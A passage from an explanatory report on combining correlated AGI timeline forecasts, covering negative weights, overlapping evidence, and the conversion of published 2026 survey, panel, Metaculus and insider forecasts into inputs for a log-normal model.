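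*On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) describes the threshold in another way that I think is easier to check against intuition. Suppose you learn that the more precise source is wrong by some amount in one direction. Below the threshold, the vaguer source has probably missed by less in that direction, or missed in the other direction. Above the threshold, it has probably missed by even more in the same direction. So a decision maker who gives the survey a negative weight is assuming that whenever the platform forecasters' dates are too late, the AI researchers' dates are probably even later.

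Forecasters have long disagreed about whether to allow negative weights. According to Clemen's review, Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper started much of the research on combining forecasts, argued that negative weights are anomalous. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, say that the usual practice of ignoring negative weights or setting them to zero has merits but is not optimal. They find that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that estimates of the weights are then very noisy.

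Physicists have faced the same choice. *Studies of event shape observables with the OPAL detector at LEP*, a particle physics paper, says that a negative weight is a legitimate way to cancel a shared error if the correlation and the ratio of the two uncertainties are known precisely enough. The physicists don't use negative weights in their own analysis because they don't know their covariance matrix well enough. A decision maker with AGI forecasts knows far less about the forecasts' errors than the physicists knew about their own.

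Setting a negative weight to zero doesn't avoid assumptions, because it has the same effect as changing the matrix. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that if forecasts are unbiased, forbidding negative weights gives the same answer as allowing them but using smaller variances and covariances for the sources that would have had them. At a correlation of 0.9, the survey has a variance of 1.00 and a covariance of 0.72 in S, and setting its weight to zero is equivalent to using 0.84 and 0.64 instead. A regulator might well find those numbers more believable, but should then put them in the matrix from the start.

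One way to test the assumed correlation and standard deviations is to ask how the combined date should respond when one source's forecast changes. With the correlation at 0.9, if the survey's median falls from 16 years to 8, the combined median rises from 4.1 to 5.3 years. AGI researchers expecting AGI much sooner would therefore make the regulator expect it later. Someone who finds that absurd doesn't believe that the correlation is 0.9 with these standard deviations.

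The matrix also implies how far apart the sources are likely to be. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the two log medians should have a standard deviation of 0.45. The actual gap is 0.98, and a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time at that correlation, compared with about 44% at a correlation of zero. The disagreement is therefore some evidence against a very high correlation, unless one of the sources has a bias that the decision maker hasn't subtracted.

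Lista warns that assuming a correlation of 1 between the errors isn't always conservative. It makes two sources worth no more than one only if they are equally precise. Otherwise, Lista shows, the variance is greatest at the threshold and falls as the correlation rises further. *Regression with strongly correlated data* also observes that the variance starts to fall where one of the weights becomes negative.

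If the correlation in the AGI example is exactly 1, the survey's error is always 1.25 times the platform's. The gap of 0.98 log years between the forecasts is then a quarter of the platform's error, so that error must be 3.92 log years, or a factor of about 50. The regulator would have to conclude with no uncertainty that AGI will arrive 43 days into 2027. The regulator's distribution is widest at a correlation of 0.8, where it is the same as the platform's.

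### When sources share evidence

One way for the decision maker to choose the correlation is to consider how much evidence the sources share. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considers two investigators who have each taken a sample from the same normal distribution and recorded only its average. The investigators know how many observations the samples share, but not which ones.

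Suppose the first source averages n₁ pieces of evidence, the second averages n₂, and m of the pieces are the same. Each piece is a separate noisy reading of the true date with an error variance of v. The variances of the two sources' errors are then v/n₁ and v/n₂. The covariance is mv/(n₁n₂), because only the shared pieces contribute to it. Putting these into the formula for two sources, the top of the first source's weight becomes:

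v/n₂ − mv/(n₁n₂) = v(n₁ − m)/(n₁n₂)

The same steps give v(n₂ − m)/(n₁n₂) as the numerator of the second source's weight. Each source's weight is therefore proportional to the number of pieces that only it has, which is n₁ − m for the first source and n₂ − m for the second.

In Zeckhauser's example, two samples of 30 and 40 observations have 10 in common, and their averages are 3.93 and 4.25. The weights are in the ratio 20 to 30, so the combined estimate is 0.4 × 3.93 + 0.6 × 4.25 = 4.122. There are 60 different observations, but the result is only as precise as an ordinary sample of about 54.5. The investigators lose the other 5.5 because they can't identify the shared observations and count each one once.

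In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) considers a decision maker who thinks that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. In the simplest case, all of the first source's evidence is also in the second's, so the amount of shared evidence, m, equals the first source's total, n₁, and the first source's weight is zero. The decision maker should then use the second source's forecast and ignore the first, even if the first source is well informed and its forecast is very different.

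The survey and the platform fit this pattern if the survey rests on 16 equal pieces of evidence and the platform on 25, with v = 16, which gives the variances of 1.00 and 0.64 used above. The correlation is then m/20. If they share 10 pieces, the correlation is 0.5 and the weights are in the ratio 6 to 15, or 0.29 and 0.71, as before. If the platform's forecasters have all 16 of the survey's pieces, the correlation is 0.8 and the survey's weight is zero.

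The survey is based on only 16 pieces of evidence, so overlap alone can't push the correlation past 0.8. With two sources of this kind, shared evidence alone can't make a weight negative. That would take something else, such as researchers and platform forecasters making the same mistake about a piece of evidence, with the researchers making it more strongly. This gives a regulator another reason to be suspicious of a correlation of 0.9 for these two forecasts, because it implies shared mistakes and the regulator would need some idea of what they are.

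With three sources, overlap alone can produce a negative weight. In the earlier example of the regulator and the two experts who share a prior with a median of 20 years, each expert publishes a median of 10. The prior can be entered as a row of S. Its variance is 1, each expert's variance is 0.5, the covariance of the prior with each expert is 0.5, and the covariance between the experts is 0.25. The weights are then −1/3 for the prior and 2/3 for each expert. The combined median is 7.9 years and the spread is 0.58, the same as under the rule that divides by the prior once.

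In this case, the negative weight removes the extra copy of the prior. With only one expert there is no extra copy, so the prior's weight is zero.

A source that has seen another's forecast doesn't necessarily contain it in this sense, because it may not have made full use of it. Clemen's review describes a test of this on American weather forecasts, in which Clemen and Murphy compared "objective" probabilities of rain from a statistical procedure with "subjective" ones from human forecasters. The human forecasts contained information that the objective ones lacked, but the forecasters hadn't made full use of the objective ones, so somebody who has both should give some weight to each. Similarly, a platform's forecasters may all have read the latest survey of AI researchers but largely ignored it, or misjudged how much weight to give it.

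### An error that every source shares

Some mistakes would affect all AGI forecasts equally. For example, every source might underestimate how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a system that can do all of a person's work. Suppose this mistake shifts every log median by the same unknown amount, which has variance c. It then adds c to every entry of S, both the variances and the covariances.

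Adding a constant to every entry leaves the combined median exactly where it was. The proof uses the fact that the weights from Winkler's model are also the ones that minimise the variance of the combined error, among all sets of weights that add up to 1, which is how physicists define the BLUE. For any weights, the variance of the weighted error is:

V(w) = the sum over all i and j of wᵢwⱼSᵢⱼ

After adding c to each entry, the variance becomes:

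V(w) + c × (w₁ + … + wₙ)² = V(w) + c

The weights add up to 1, so the extra term adds c to the combined variance whatever the weights are. This increase is the same for every set of weights, so the best weights and the combined median stay the same.

For example, adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 (c = 0.25) to the matrix with a correlation of 0.5 raises the variances to 1.25 and 0.89 and the covariance to 0.65. The weights are still 0.29 and 0.71, and the median is still 7.9 years. The combined variance rises from 0.57 to 0.82, and the standard deviation from 0.76 to 0.91.

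The correlation has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.62. If the regulator had raised the correlation to 0.62 directly, without changing the variances, the median would have moved to 7.5 years, with a spread of 0.78. So the effect of "more correlated" errors on the forecast depends on whether the regulator thinks there is an additional shared error or that more of the existing error is shared.

Lista describes a related way to see the weights, which splits each source's variance into a shared part and a separate part. The shared part is the covariance, here 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for the survey and 0.24 for the platform. The weights are inversely proportional to these separate parts, as if they were the variances of two sources with unrelated errors. This works only while the weights are positive. At a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 0.72, which is greater than the platform's total variance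 of 0.64, so the platform's separate part would be negative.

The result holds for a flat prior, or for a prior that contains the same error. If the regulator's prior does not contain it, the shared error makes all the sources less reliable relative to the prior, so the prior gets more weight. With an unrelated prior at 12 years and a spread of 1.0, adding the shared error moves the combined median in the example from 9.2 to 9.6 years.

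### How much can many sources tell you?

Adding more forecasts reduces the spread only down to a certain point. Suppose there are n sources, each with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ. By symmetry, each source has a weight of 1/n. The combined variance is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each multiplied by 1/n²:

combined variance = σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

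The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. However many sources there are, the variance never falls below ρσ², so the precision (one over the variance) never rises above 1/(ρσ²).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that these limits "tend to be remarkably low" for normal errors. They measure the information in dependent sources by the number of independent sources that would be as good. When all n sources have the same error variance and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones, although in some cases he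 can only put bounds on that number.

The table shows the equivalent number of independent sources, with the spread in brackets, assuming each source's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 log years.

| Number of sources | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 (0.55) | 1.5 (0.65) | 1.07 (0.77) |
| 10 | 3.6 (0.42) | 1.8 (0.59) | 1.10 (0.76) |
| 100 | 4.8 (0.36) | 1.98 (0.57) | 1.11 (0.76) |
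| No limit | 5 (0.36) | 2 (0.57) | 1.11 (0.76) |

By August 2025, 1,741 people had answered the Metaculus question. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their forecasts together would provide slightly less information than those of two independent forecasters. The size of a survey or platform is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it deserves.

Research on economic and business forecasts is consistent with this, according to Clemen's review. Libby and Blashfield found that combining the first two or three forecasts gives most of the improvement in accuracy. Clemen and Guerard applied the idea of equivalent independent experts to forecasts of American national output, and concluded that it didn't seem worthwhile to obtain more than one econometric forecast. Hogarth recommended using more forecasters, between 6 and 20, with a larger number if they differ more from each other.

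One forecast whose error is unrelated to the others' can reduce uncertainty more than many similar forecasts. Suppose a regulator has ten forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.59. Adding ninety more such forecasts lowers it to 0.57, while adding a single equally noisy forecast with an unrelated error lowers it to 0.48. For AGI, such a forecast is hard to find, because someone who has read nothing about AI might have an unrelated error but is unlikely to have a standard deviation as small as 0.8.

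## How are published AGI forecasts prepared for the model?

For each source, the normal model takes a median wait in log years and the variance of the source's error. AGI forecasters instead give calendar years, probabilities of arrival by some date, or remarks in interviews, and they often mean different events. Converting these into model inputs requires several small decisions, a few of which can double a source's median. The dates below come from the forecasters, but the conversions are illustrative.

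### The forecasts in late 2026

AI Impacts published the latest survey of AI researchers, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

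The previous round shows how much uncertainty surrounds the 50% dates of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 for every task. For every occupation, it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer questions about AI in repeated rounds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) expects it in 2047. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms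 a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Metaculus has two AGI questions. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and of October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Only the second question includes the condition about robots. It is easy to use outdated values by accident. For example, 80,000 Hours says in its text that, as of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, but its summary table still has the January 2025 figure of 2027.

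The newest forecasts predict the earliest arrival of AGI. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast was based mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. The same month, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

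| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date of answers | 50% date | Other published points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, tasks question | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | 2042 | In 2023: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, occupations question | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 | In 2023: 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
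| LEAP experts | AI above the 90th percentile in all mainly non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A lower bar than the next row | July 2026 | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Four conditions, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 | 25% by 2029 (February 2026) |
| AI Futures authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | | 35–65% before 2028, with no major slowdown |
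| Shane Legg | AGI, with no definition reported | November 2026 | | 65% by 2028 |

### One starting date

Each forecast enters the model as the natural logarithm of the number of years from the end of 2026 to the forecast date. A forecast that gives only a year counts as the end of that year. The researchers' forecast of 2042 is therefore 16 years away and enters the model as 2.77. The two Metaculus medians are 5.8 and 1.6 years away, or 1.76 and 0.50 in log years.

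If "2042" meant the start of the year, the wait would be 15 years, a difference of only 0.06 log years. The same ambiguity matters far more for a near date. The Russian phrase for Legg's forecast could mean "before 2028" or "by 2028", so his 65% could apply to a wait of one year or two. Those waits are 0.69 log years apart, about as much as the standard deviation the example assumes for the insiders. A decision maker should look up the original wording of any forecast with a date this near.

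### A spread from two quantiles

If an arrival distribution is normal in log years, any two points on its curve determine its standard deviation. Suppose the source gives probability a to arrival within t₁ years and probability b to arrival within t₂ years. Write z(a) for the number of standard deviations from the centre at which a normal curve reaches probability a. Then:

σ = (ln t₂ − ln t₁) / (z(b) − z(a))

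Adamczewski gives the 20% and 80% points of the 2023 survey's tasks forecast as 2031 and 2110, which were 8 and 87 years away at the end of 2023. The natural logarithms of 8 and 87 differ by 2.39. On a normal curve, the 20% and 80% points are 1.68 standard deviations apart, so the spread is 2.39/1.68 = 1.42 log years. The 10% and 50% points give 1.40, so a normal curve fits reasonably well. For the occupations question, the 20% and 80% points are 2051 and 2843, which give a spread of 2.0.

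The same method gives a spread of 1.47 for the Metaculus quartiles of August 2025. Each calculation measures time from the date of the answers. Measuring from the end of 2026 instead would increase the 2023 survey's spread to 1.68.

Legg gives only one point on his curve, so the decision maker has to assume a spread to find the median. With a spread of 0.7 log years, a 65% chance within two years implies a median of 1.5 years, or July 2028. If he meant a 65% chance before 2028, the median is 0.8 years, or October 2027. The AI Futures range of 35–65% before 2028 implies medians between 0.8 and 1.3 years.

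### Bringing an old survey up to date

The researchers answered in December 2024, when 2042 was 18 years away. Subtracting two years gives 16, but the decision maker also knows that AGI on this definition didn't arrive in 2025 or 2026, so the probability the researchers gave to those two years has to move to later ones.

If the 2024 answers have the same spread as those of 2023, 1.42 log years, a distribution with a median of 18 years gives a 6% chance of arrival in the first two years. The decision maker removes that part and rescales the rest to 100%. The new median is the point where the original cumulative probability reaches 53%, which is 6% plus half of the remaining 94%. That is 20 years from the end of 2024, or 18 from the end of 2026. With a narrower spread of 1.0, the chance of arrival in the first two years would be 1.4%, and the median wait from the end of 2026 would be 16.3 years.

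Whether AGI has "not arrived" depends on the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If AGI instead means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, it clearly has not arrived.

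The researchers also answered nearly two years ago, so their forecasts don't include any updates they would make in response to AI progress since then. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the wait until the 50% date fell from 24 years to 18. The passing of a year alone would have reduced it to 23, and the further drop from 23 to 18 is a shift of 0.25 log years. If the researchers had kept shifting at this rate for two more years, their median would now be about 10 years away instead of 16.

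That correction assumes that forecasts will keep moving in the same direction, which they don't always do. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026. A more cautious choice is to keep the median and add variance for the missing news. Two unrelated yearly shifts of 0.25 add 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 to the variance, which raises a standard deviation of 1.0 to only 1.06.

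### When AGI may not arrive this century

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median is later than 2050. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across the panel and may come from different people.

One way to find the median is to treat the other 20% as late arrival. The curve then passes through 40% at 24 years and 80% at 73 years. The formula for two quantiles gives a spread of 1.02 log years and a median of 31 years, around the end of 2057. Entering 2050 as the median would be seven years too early.

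Another way is to treat some of the 20% as the probability that AGI never arrives. A normal curve in log years can't represent this, because its cumulative probability always approaches 100%. The decision maker would have to combine the sources' distributions assuming AGI arrives, combine their probabilities of "never" separately, and multiply the first result by one minus the second. The Metaculus forecast barely needs this step, since forecasters gave almost no probability to arrival after 2199.

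### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Some forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although in the same post they call for a pause or slower development. The AI Impacts survey instructs respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*.

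A decision maker who wants an unconditional forecast needs two more numbers, the probability of a slowdown and the chance of arrival if it happens. Take 50% as the middle of the AI Futures range for arrival before 2028. If the regulator thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, and that it would cut the chance of arrival before 2028 to 10%, the result is:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

With a spread of 0.7, the median moves from 1.0 to 1.2 years. The regulator shouldn't apply this adjustment to Metaculus, whose question sets no such condition, because its forecasters have presumably already allowed for a slowdown. A slowdown would delay AGI and shift the errors of every source's forecast in the same direction, so the uncertainty about it also belongs in the covariances.

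### Different definitions

Secondary sources can get definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the survey's tasks question is about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The question is actually about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much harder standard. A regulator who relied on the paraphrase would think AI researchers were far more sceptical than they are.

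The decision maker first has to choose one event to forecast, then judge how much earlier or later each source's event is likely to come. This difference is a bias of uncertain size, so it changes both the source's median and its error variance.

Suppose a regulator wants to know when AI will be able to do all non-physical work, but the survey covers every task, including physical ones. The survey's event should come later, and the regulator guesses that it takes 1.5 times as long, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log years. Dividing the survey's median of 16 years by 1.5 gives 10.7 years. If the survey's error variance was 1.0, adding the guess's variance of 0.16 raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to √(1.0 + 0.16) = 1.08.

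80,000 Hours argues that the Metaculus question is too hard because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and too easy because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If the regulator can't tell which flaw matters more, the expected bias is zero and only the variance changes. Uncertainty of 0.4 log years about the bias raises a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.89.

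The survey's two questions have the largest gap. Their dates are 16 and 72 years away, a difference of 1.5 log years. A regulator who considers them equally good ways of asking about the same thing could use the midpoint in log years, which is 34 years, and add 0.75² = 0.56 to the variance. This median is more than double the 16 years from the tasks question. Adamczewski combined both questions into one forecast for 2023 and got a 50% date of 2073. He also found that the tasks date had been reported far more widely than the occupations date, so people who know only one number from this survey probably know the earlier one.

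### Why disagreement isn't error

The survey's published spread of 1.42 describes its combined curve, not the standard deviation of its error. The combined curve is a linear pool of the respondents' own curves, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls a mixture. Its variance is the average variance of the individual curves, which reflects how unsure each researcher is, plus the variance of their centres, which reflects how much the researchers disagree.

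Adamczewski's tables provide enough to estimate both parts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the respondents asked to answer in years gave median answers for every task of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. A respondent who gave those three answers would have a spread of about 0.90. The middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ran from 7 to 50 years, which implies a disagreement of about 0.95. The combined spread is √(0.90² + 0.95²) = 1.31, close to the published one, and disagreement accounts for slightly more than half of the variance.

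Disagreement among respondents is a poor guide to how wrong their central estimate is. Roughly 850 people answered this version of the question. If their errors were unrelated, averaging would shrink the 0.95 to about 0.03 log years, and the survey's date would be accurate to within about 3%. That is implausible, because changing the wording moved the date by much more. AI Impacts gave the other half of the sample a number of years and asked for the probability, and their median answer reached 50% at 40 years instead of 20. The survey assigns the wordings at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, so the gap comes from the wording and not from who answered. The gap is 0.69 log years, more than twenty times the 0.03 expected if errors were unrelated.

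The scatter among researchers is a poor guide to the error that remains after averaging their forecasts. If there are many researchers, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, the scatter has a variance of (1 − r)σ² and the error of the average has a variance of about rσ². The survey measures only the first of these. The table shows how large the second could be when the scatter is 0.95.

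| Correlation between researchers' errors | Standard deviation of each researcher's error | Standard deviation of the group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 1.90 |

Like the two thermometers in the sun, a group of researchers could agree perfectly and still all be wrong.

Polls that report only shares of opinion need even more care. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI in three to five years, which a decision maker could use as a central estimate. Treating the shares as a probability distribution over arrival dates, however, would give a 22.3% chance that AGI already exists. Perhaps none of the researchers holds that view, since some are confident that it exists and the rest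 think it doesn't.

A forecaster's stated spread can also be narrower than the real error. Less than three months before its November update, AI Futures published forecasts from its model. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as AI Futures now infers from METR's estimate. That estimate is itself uncertain, but a decision maker might reasonably give the AI Futures forecast a larger standard deviation than AI Futures does.

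Who answers a survey can also bias it, though probably by less. The *FAQ* says that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected human-level AI sooner, so the survey's dates may be slightly too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of the opposite bias, since surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The *FAQ* recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

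### The inputs of the three-source example

The table gives the basis for each number in the example of a survey, a platform and a group of insiders.

| Source | Median wait | Basis for the median | Standard deviation of the error | Basis for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 16 years | The researchers' 2042 date for every task | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Platform | 6 years | Metaculus' October 2032, rounded up from 5.8 years | 0.8 | Assumed |
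| Insiders | 2.5 years | Demis Hassabis' "two to three years" in October 2026 | 0.7 | Assumed |

None of the medians is corrected for bias. The survey median would be up to 2 years later if it accounted for AGI not having arrived since December 2024, and a different definition of AGI could make it much earlier or later. The insiders' median is already late compared with the November forecasts, since Legg's implies 1.5 years or less and those of AI Futures imply about 1 year. It fits company leaders as a group better, because 80,000 Hours summarized their statements as putting AGI 2 to 5 years away, though that was before most of 2026 had passed. AI Futures' authors work outside the companies but rely heavily on an estimate of one company's internal pace, so it's unclear whether their forecasts belong with the insiders'.

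The calculation above would give a standard deviation of 1.0 for the survey if about half of the variance in each researcher's error were common to all of them. This value also lies between the 1.42 of the published tasks curve and the 0.69 implied by Adamczewski's alternative summary, which takes the median of the respondents' curves and combines tasks with occupations. Treating the insiders' "2 to 5 years" as the middle half of a distribution would give a standard deviation of 0.68, but it is a range of statements by different people.

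The platform's assumed width of 0.8 is the most generous assumption, because Metaculus' own quartiles imply 1.47. Part of that 1.47 is presumably disagreement among its forecasters, but nobody knows how much. If the model used the published widths for the survey and the platform, with a correlation of 0.5, their combined median would move from 7.9 to 10.1 years, because the platform would no longer count as the more precise source.

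The example's forecasts also make a very late arrival unlikely. Its survey gives a 6% chance that AGI takes until 2100 or later and its platform about 0.1%, while the LEAP experts give 20%. A regulator who shares the LEAP experts' doubts would need wider distributions, or a separate probability that AGI never arrives.

The error covariance matrix also needs a correlation for each pair of sources, and none of the published forecasts includes one.

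## How far do surveys, platforms and insiders err together?

The errors of AGI forecasts are likely to be correlated for four reasons. Some events that will speed up or delay AGI are unforeseeable to everyone. Forecasters use the same public benchmarks and trend lines, and they read one another's work. People inside the AI companies also share private data and incentives, so their errors are more correlated with each other's than with outsiders'.

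### Events that nobody can foresee

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months making and debating forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists their reasons for expecting AI to take longer, including wars, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns. Researchers answering surveys, Metaculus forecasters and company chief executives cannot know whether these will happen. If a war delays AGI by ten years, the forecasts from every source that didn't predict the war will be too early.

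Write m for the log wait that someone would forecast if they made perfect use of everything known today, and u for the effect of later surprises. The true log wait is θ = m + u, so the error of source i is:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − m) − u

The part in brackets is the source's own mistake, which more skill or reading could reduce. The surprise, u, is the same in every source's error. If u is uncorrelated with the sources' mistakes, and those mistakes are uncorrelated with each other, the covariance of any two errors is the variance of u.

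The table shows the resulting correlations for the running example's standard deviations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 log years. The AGI calculations in this section are illustrative.

| Standard deviation of the surprise | Survey and platform | Survey and insiders | Platform and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

A surprise of 0.4 log years multiplies or divides the wait by about 1.5, and one of 0.55 by about 1.7. The last row is the upper limit, because the insiders' total error includes the surprise and so can't vary less than it does. Reaching that limit would require the insiders to have made perfect use of today's evidence, which is hard to believe. Even with a moderate surprise, the errors of three groups who had never read the same article would be positively correlated.

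### The same charts

Many forecasters also rely on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version, measured by how long a human expert would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for their earlier forecasts of an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, and all four involved METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

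Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same series to predict in January that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model. She and the AI Futures forecasters had both underestimated progress because the trend line had become steeper.

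The chart could also mislead people in the other direction. If Naam is right in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, anyone who converts the chart directly into a date for AGI will expect AGI too soon. He compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the models manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations of METR's series give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, since its task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam's OpenAI figure also depends on his own adjustments.

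The same mistake would affect each source differently. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if time horizons double every four months. Adding 20 months to each median moves the insiders' from 2.5 years to 4.2, the platform's from 6 to 7.7, and the survey's from 16 to 17.7. In log years these corrections are 0.51, 0.25 and 0.10. So mistakes about the next few years should produce a stronger correlation between the platform and the insiders than between either and the survey.

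Turning time horizons into dates also requires guessing what time horizon an AI would need to replace human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what that horizon is, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters who use the chart have probably read each other's guesses.

### Forecasters who read one another

Forecasters don't always converge after reading each other's forecasts. Hadshar reports that over the tournament's four months, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. Here "advanced AI" means a system that passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase. At the end, after both groups had read the same arguments,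 the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

When forecasters converge, their errors become more alike, whether or not their forecasts improve. A superforecaster who moves towards the group's median replaces part of their own error with part of the group's.

The people who make the most-quoted forecasts also know each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them a small world and notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, is a panellist on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. A regulator who treats a LEAP forecast and 80,000 Hours' review as independent therefore counts part of Todd's view twice.

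### What insiders know and what they want

Insiders have evidence that survey respondents and platform forecasters lack. In 2026 Anthropic trained three models that it had not released by early November, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists by codename. This evidence should make insiders' errors less like outsiders', but it makes insiders' errors more like each other's, because people at one company see the same internal results. Similar dates from ten employees of one company may therefore be little more informative than a date from one of them.

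Insiders' incentives may also be similar, but it's unclear which way they push the dates. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, so it might want investors to think that AGI is near. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report, published in August, understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also has reasons to reveal less, since it doesn't want to help its competitors. A regulator shouldn't assume that financial incentives always make insiders' dates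 too early.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares predictions made over the previous 18 months with what happened. The predictions came from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and Todd himself. The table gives his main comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and the Millennium problems are famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

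| What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, who expected more than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
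| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
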